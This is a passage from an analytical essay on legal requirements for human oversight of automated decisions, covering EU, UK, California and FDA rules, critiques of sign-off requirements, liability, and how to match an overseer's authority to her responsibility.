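The EU's highest court extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, since the lender usually can't explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22.

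The judgment sets no rate of agreement between clerks and scores above which a score counts as a decision, and an agreement rate alone couldn't show whether clerks read the files. A bank that wants to show that its clerks really review files needs other evidence, such as how long they spend on each file and whether they notice wrong scores.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the overseer more directly. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the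 system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

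These two articles match the evidence on oversight fairly well, particularly in treating competence and authority as separate requirements. But neither requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches or limits her caseload. The legislators also chose the least demanding remedy for automation bias, which is to make the overseer aware of it.

The Act also had a broader duty in Article 4, which required every organisation that develops or uses AI to ensure that its staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators justified the change by saying that the stricter duty didn't suit every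 organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

This probably reduces safety less than it might seem to, because there is little evidence that general AI courses help people catch a particular system's errors. The competence requirement in Article 26 matters more. The Omnibus did not change the wording of that requirement or of Article 14, but it allows the European Commission to limit how Article 14 applies to AI in certain products if other EU product rules give equal or better protection.

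The bigger change for overseers is that both articles, which were due to apply from August 2026, have been delayed. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A model of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly, although the Act has a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

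### Britain and California

The UK kept the idea behind Article 22 but reversed its default. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the counterpart for law enforcement, has used the same test in full since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

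In the UK, an organisation can now make many automated decisions that the old rule would have prohibited, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

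A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many employers seem to fall short of this. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) reports that they often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, partly to clarify which decisions the rules cover.

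The EU and UK rules give employers a reason to exaggerate how much their human reviewers do. If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the specific right to human intervention. Other duties may still apply, as LOTI notes for public bodies. But an applicant whose reviewer clicks through 200 rejections an hour may get neither a human judgment nor the safeguards for an automated decision.

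California's privacy regulator tried to close this loophole by defining the reviewer's job. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, the regulations finalised in 2025 count human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, from January 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must give notice and usually let people opt out. In many cases they can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

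California then went further for dismissals. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use output that this reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data. Once it is clear that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system.

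The corroboration requirement has a serious weakness, because the reviewer is allowed to rely on the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse scanner misses half of a worker's parcels and the software recommends firing her for being slow. A manager who checks the scanner log will find the same low count. The law permits this double counting of evidence, although it also lets the manager look at personnel files or interview witnesses. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes an earlier draft that required "an independent investigation", which would probably have caught the scanner's fault.

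Lawmakers narrowed the bill in other ways too. Its predecessor, vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Lawmakers removed a provision from the current bill that would have let workers sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so the penalty alone makes reviewing cheaper than skipping it only when the chance of being caught is above 24 percent. A public prosecutor can seek more than the penalty, including punitive damages, so the law's deterrent effect depends on how actively officials enforce it.

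### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the reviewer's role when deciding whether software needs regulation as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a product like the one in MASAI would be a regulated device however carefully radiologists checked its output.

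The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It generally expects exempt software to describe its logic, data and limits in plain language. It also recognises that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Under the revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

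The exemption depends on what the clinician is able to review, whether or not she reviews it. This is understandable, since a regulator can inspect a product more easily than its users' habits. But an explanation does little to protect patients if the physician is unlikely to check it because she has six minutes per appointment and the software has been right all week.

Another new California law, AB 1979, addresses the same problem by barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. If autonomous AI will outperform physicians on some tasks, as the *JAMA* paper predicts, a law like this would prevent patients from benefiting, but it would also protect them from clinics testing that prediction on them if it is wrong.

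### Meaningful, effective or a formality

Most of these tests concern whether the reviewer has authority, information and some competence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, also covers results. It defines oversight as meaningful if a person is actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions, and is not just completing a procedure. Oversight is effective if it tangibly prevents or reduces harm, promotes fairness and makes decisions better and more accountable. The paper does not claim to interpret the law.

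The definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" overlap because both refer to better decisions. They are easier to use if "meaningful" describes what the reviewer is in a position to contribute and "effective" describes what happens to people as a result. The reviewer in the earlier example, who made 30 right overrides and 32 wrong ones, could have full authority, every record and plenty of time. She would probably satisfy every legal test described so far, but the decisions would be slightly more accurate without her.

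Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS says effective oversight requires that the overseer have a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's public employment service shows how someone can have formal authority to override without the freedom to use it. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

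The fourth condition concerns what the overseer wants. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A person with the authority to correct a biased system may therefore share its bias, or believe that her employer does.

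The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were acting by itself. This seems a sensible default because it removes the incentive to call a process "decision support" when someone merely signs the output, and it leaves the organisation free to show that its reviewers do more than sign.

### Green's criticism of oversight requirements

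In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that they are mistaken in principle. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human input be meaningful. Green argues that they all presume abilities that people mostly lack, and that requiring "meaningful" input doesn't supply those abilities. People defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and may apply an algorithm's output more harshly to some groups than to others.

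His other objection is that oversight requirements make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that wants to use an unreliable risk score can answer critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The tool then goes into use without anyone showing that it works, and when it causes harm, attention turns to the official. The EDPS gives the same warning, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases. Its makers relied on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time or understanding to do so.

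Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its planned oversight works, rather than just promise to supervise the tool. The public could then review and approve the justification. If the evidence showed that officials could not catch the tool's errors, the agency would have to improve the oversight or abandon the tool.

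The evidence supports a somewhat weaker version of the first objection. The hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores, and clinicians working with AI beat both alternatives in three of the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. People can sometimes oversee AI well, but nobody can tell from a policy document whether they will. This strengthens the case for Green's alternative, because testing is most useful when the result is uncertain.

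The alternative also has drawbacks. A small town may not have enough cases for a proper trial. Requiring proof only for new tools also protects the agency's existing process. An office where tired staff decide claims by hand may never have shown that its process works, so a fair rule would test both the new tool and the process already in use.

### Review as a right to be heard

Someone could accept all of Green's claims about accuracy and still want the law to guarantee a human reviewer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of the roles a person can have in an automated process. A person can also give reasons for a decision, be accountable for it, or protect the dignity of whoever it affects. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want a person to fill, because someone who suits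 one role may be useless in another.

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, doesn't depend on a reviewer's vigilance, because the affected person chooses the case and says what is wrong with it. Appeals therefore avoid much of the difficulty of routine checking, where reviewers get bored searching a thousand correct decisions for a few errors. A claimant can also provide evidence that was never in the file, such as a payslip.

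But many people don't appeal. If 5 percent of people who receive a wrong decision appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, an office that makes 1,000 wrong decisions will correct only 40. Those who don't appeal may be ill, afraid of the authorities, or unaware that software was involved. Even a successful appeal corrects only one case. Robodebt continued for years while tribunals struck down individual debts.

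The dignity argument is harder to weigh because no accuracy score can confirm or refute it. It supports the father's claim to a hearing, before he loses custody, with a person who can change the result, but it gives him little reason to care whether an official he never meets has approved the software's output. A sham review may even be worse for his dignity than open automation, because he is told that someone considered his case when no one did. The reply to Green is therefore a strong defence of hearings and appeals but a weak one of mandatory sign-off on every decision.

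### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

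One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but the control room indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts emphasised their mistake, though the indicator's designers had made that mistake very easy to make. Elish also discusses the pilots of Air France flight 447.

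The legal aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe fits the pattern closely. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator behind the wheel was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber, which had removed the protections that might have made up for her inattention, reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

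This operator was partly to blame because she was looking away from the road. Elish's concern is whether a person's blame is in proportion to how much she could control. A useful test is whether a careful and competent person in the same job would probably have prevented the harm. The Volvo experiments suggest that even an attentive operator might have failed to prevent it.

Organisations can also create the inattention they later punish. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that, in his own research, people given direct answers by an AI system relied on it more over time and then had trouble detecting even obvious errors. If a manager introduces such a system to save time, sets targets that assume staff will accept its answers, and then disciplines an employee for accepting a wrong one, the manager is blaming the employee for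 working in the way the targets assumed.

### How liability affects a professional's choice

Courts rarely hold a caseworker personally liable for her mistakes. The GDPR, the AI Act and SB 947 impose their duties on organisations, and the GDPR lets people claim compensation from the organisation that broke the rules. From December 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Those rules won't cover a claimant whose only loss is a stopped benefit.

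Physicians are more exposed to liability. In the United States, a patient can generally sue a physician whose care falls below the professional standard and causes harm. Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that this encourages physicians to ignore AI advice that departs from standard care, even when the advice is good. A physician who ignores such advice and gives standard care usually has a defence if the patient is harmed, but one who follows it has departed from the standard.

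Two experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors may see things differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults read about a physician choosing a drug dose with AI advice. The advice was either standard or unusual, the physician either accepted or rejected it, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour physicians who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose. Following the AI's advice was therefore less risky for physicians than legal scholars had feared.

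In a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Only the AI result differed between versions of each case. The table shows roughly what share sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
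| AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants were much harsher when the radiologist had overridden a correct alert, but agreeing with the software's mistake gave no clear protection compared with using no software. Telling participants how often the alerts were false alarms made them more lenient, at least in the brain-bleed case. Without that figure, people may assume that only a careless radiologist would ignore a warning.

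Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. The patient was ill in every version of the radiology study, so the study can't show how people judge a radiologist who follows a false alarm. Such cases may rarely reach a jury anyway, because a patient recalled for an unnecessary scan has less to sue over.

That asymmetry can distort decisions even when nobody sues. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 20 unnecessary recalls. A radiologist who cares only about patients should dismiss an alert when the chance of cancer is below about 4.8 percent. If she also fears that ignoring an alert could ruin her career, and counts this as an additional harm twice as bad as the missed cancer, she will dismiss it only below about 1.6 percent. Every patient between those two figures gets an unnecessary recall. Her override rate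 will fall, and her hospital could mistake this for growing trust in the software.

A physician faces pressure to reject an AI system's advice when it recommends something unusual and her colleagues, lawyers and insurers all regard standard care as safe. Liability can thus make the same physician follow the system's warnings too often and its unusual advice too seldom. A hospital can reduce both effects by writing down when staff may override the system, recording the system's local error rates, and promising to cover a physician who followed the agreed procedure, although it can't guarantee how a jury will decide.

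### Matching authority, ability and responsibility in a job description

An organisation can prevent much of this mismatch when it writes the overseer's job description. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight must be explicitly assigned, with clear goals for each person involved. Beyond monitoring single decisions and trends, they add a third layer of oversight, in which a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. "The caseworker is responsible for all decisions made with the system" fails this standard because it gives her all the responsibility without any powers.

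A better description lists each responsibility next to the authority and ability it requires. Here is one for the invented benefits office.

| The caseworker answers for | Authority she needs | Ability she needs | Who answers for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her decision on each claim she reviews | To continue a payment without anyone's approval | The original records, 12 minutes per claim, and practice on claims of that kind | The manager, for claims beyond her daily limit |
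| Reporting an error that she sees repeatedly | To pause automatic suspensions of the same kind | A named contact and a way to compare cases with colleagues | The technical team, for finding the cause and checking past cases |
| Explaining decisions and hearing objections | To reverse a decision, including a colleague's | An account of the score that she can check against the file | The supplier, for describing the software accurately |

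If any cell in a row is empty, the office has to fill it or move the responsibility to someone else. It can't hold a caseworker responsible for errors in records she can't open. It should also assign each duty in the right-hand column to a named person. Otherwise, the description will only shift the blame to someone one level up who also had little control over the error.

The description is most likely to fail at the daily limit. At 12 minutes per claim and six hours of reviewing a day, the caseworker can properly examine 30 claims. When the thirty-first arrives, the manager can add staff, let the claim wait, or allow the software to decide it. If the software decides, the office should record the decision as automated and give the claimant the rights that apply to automated decisions. Asking the caseworker to approve the claim in the last minute of her shift would put her name on a decision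 she didn't make.
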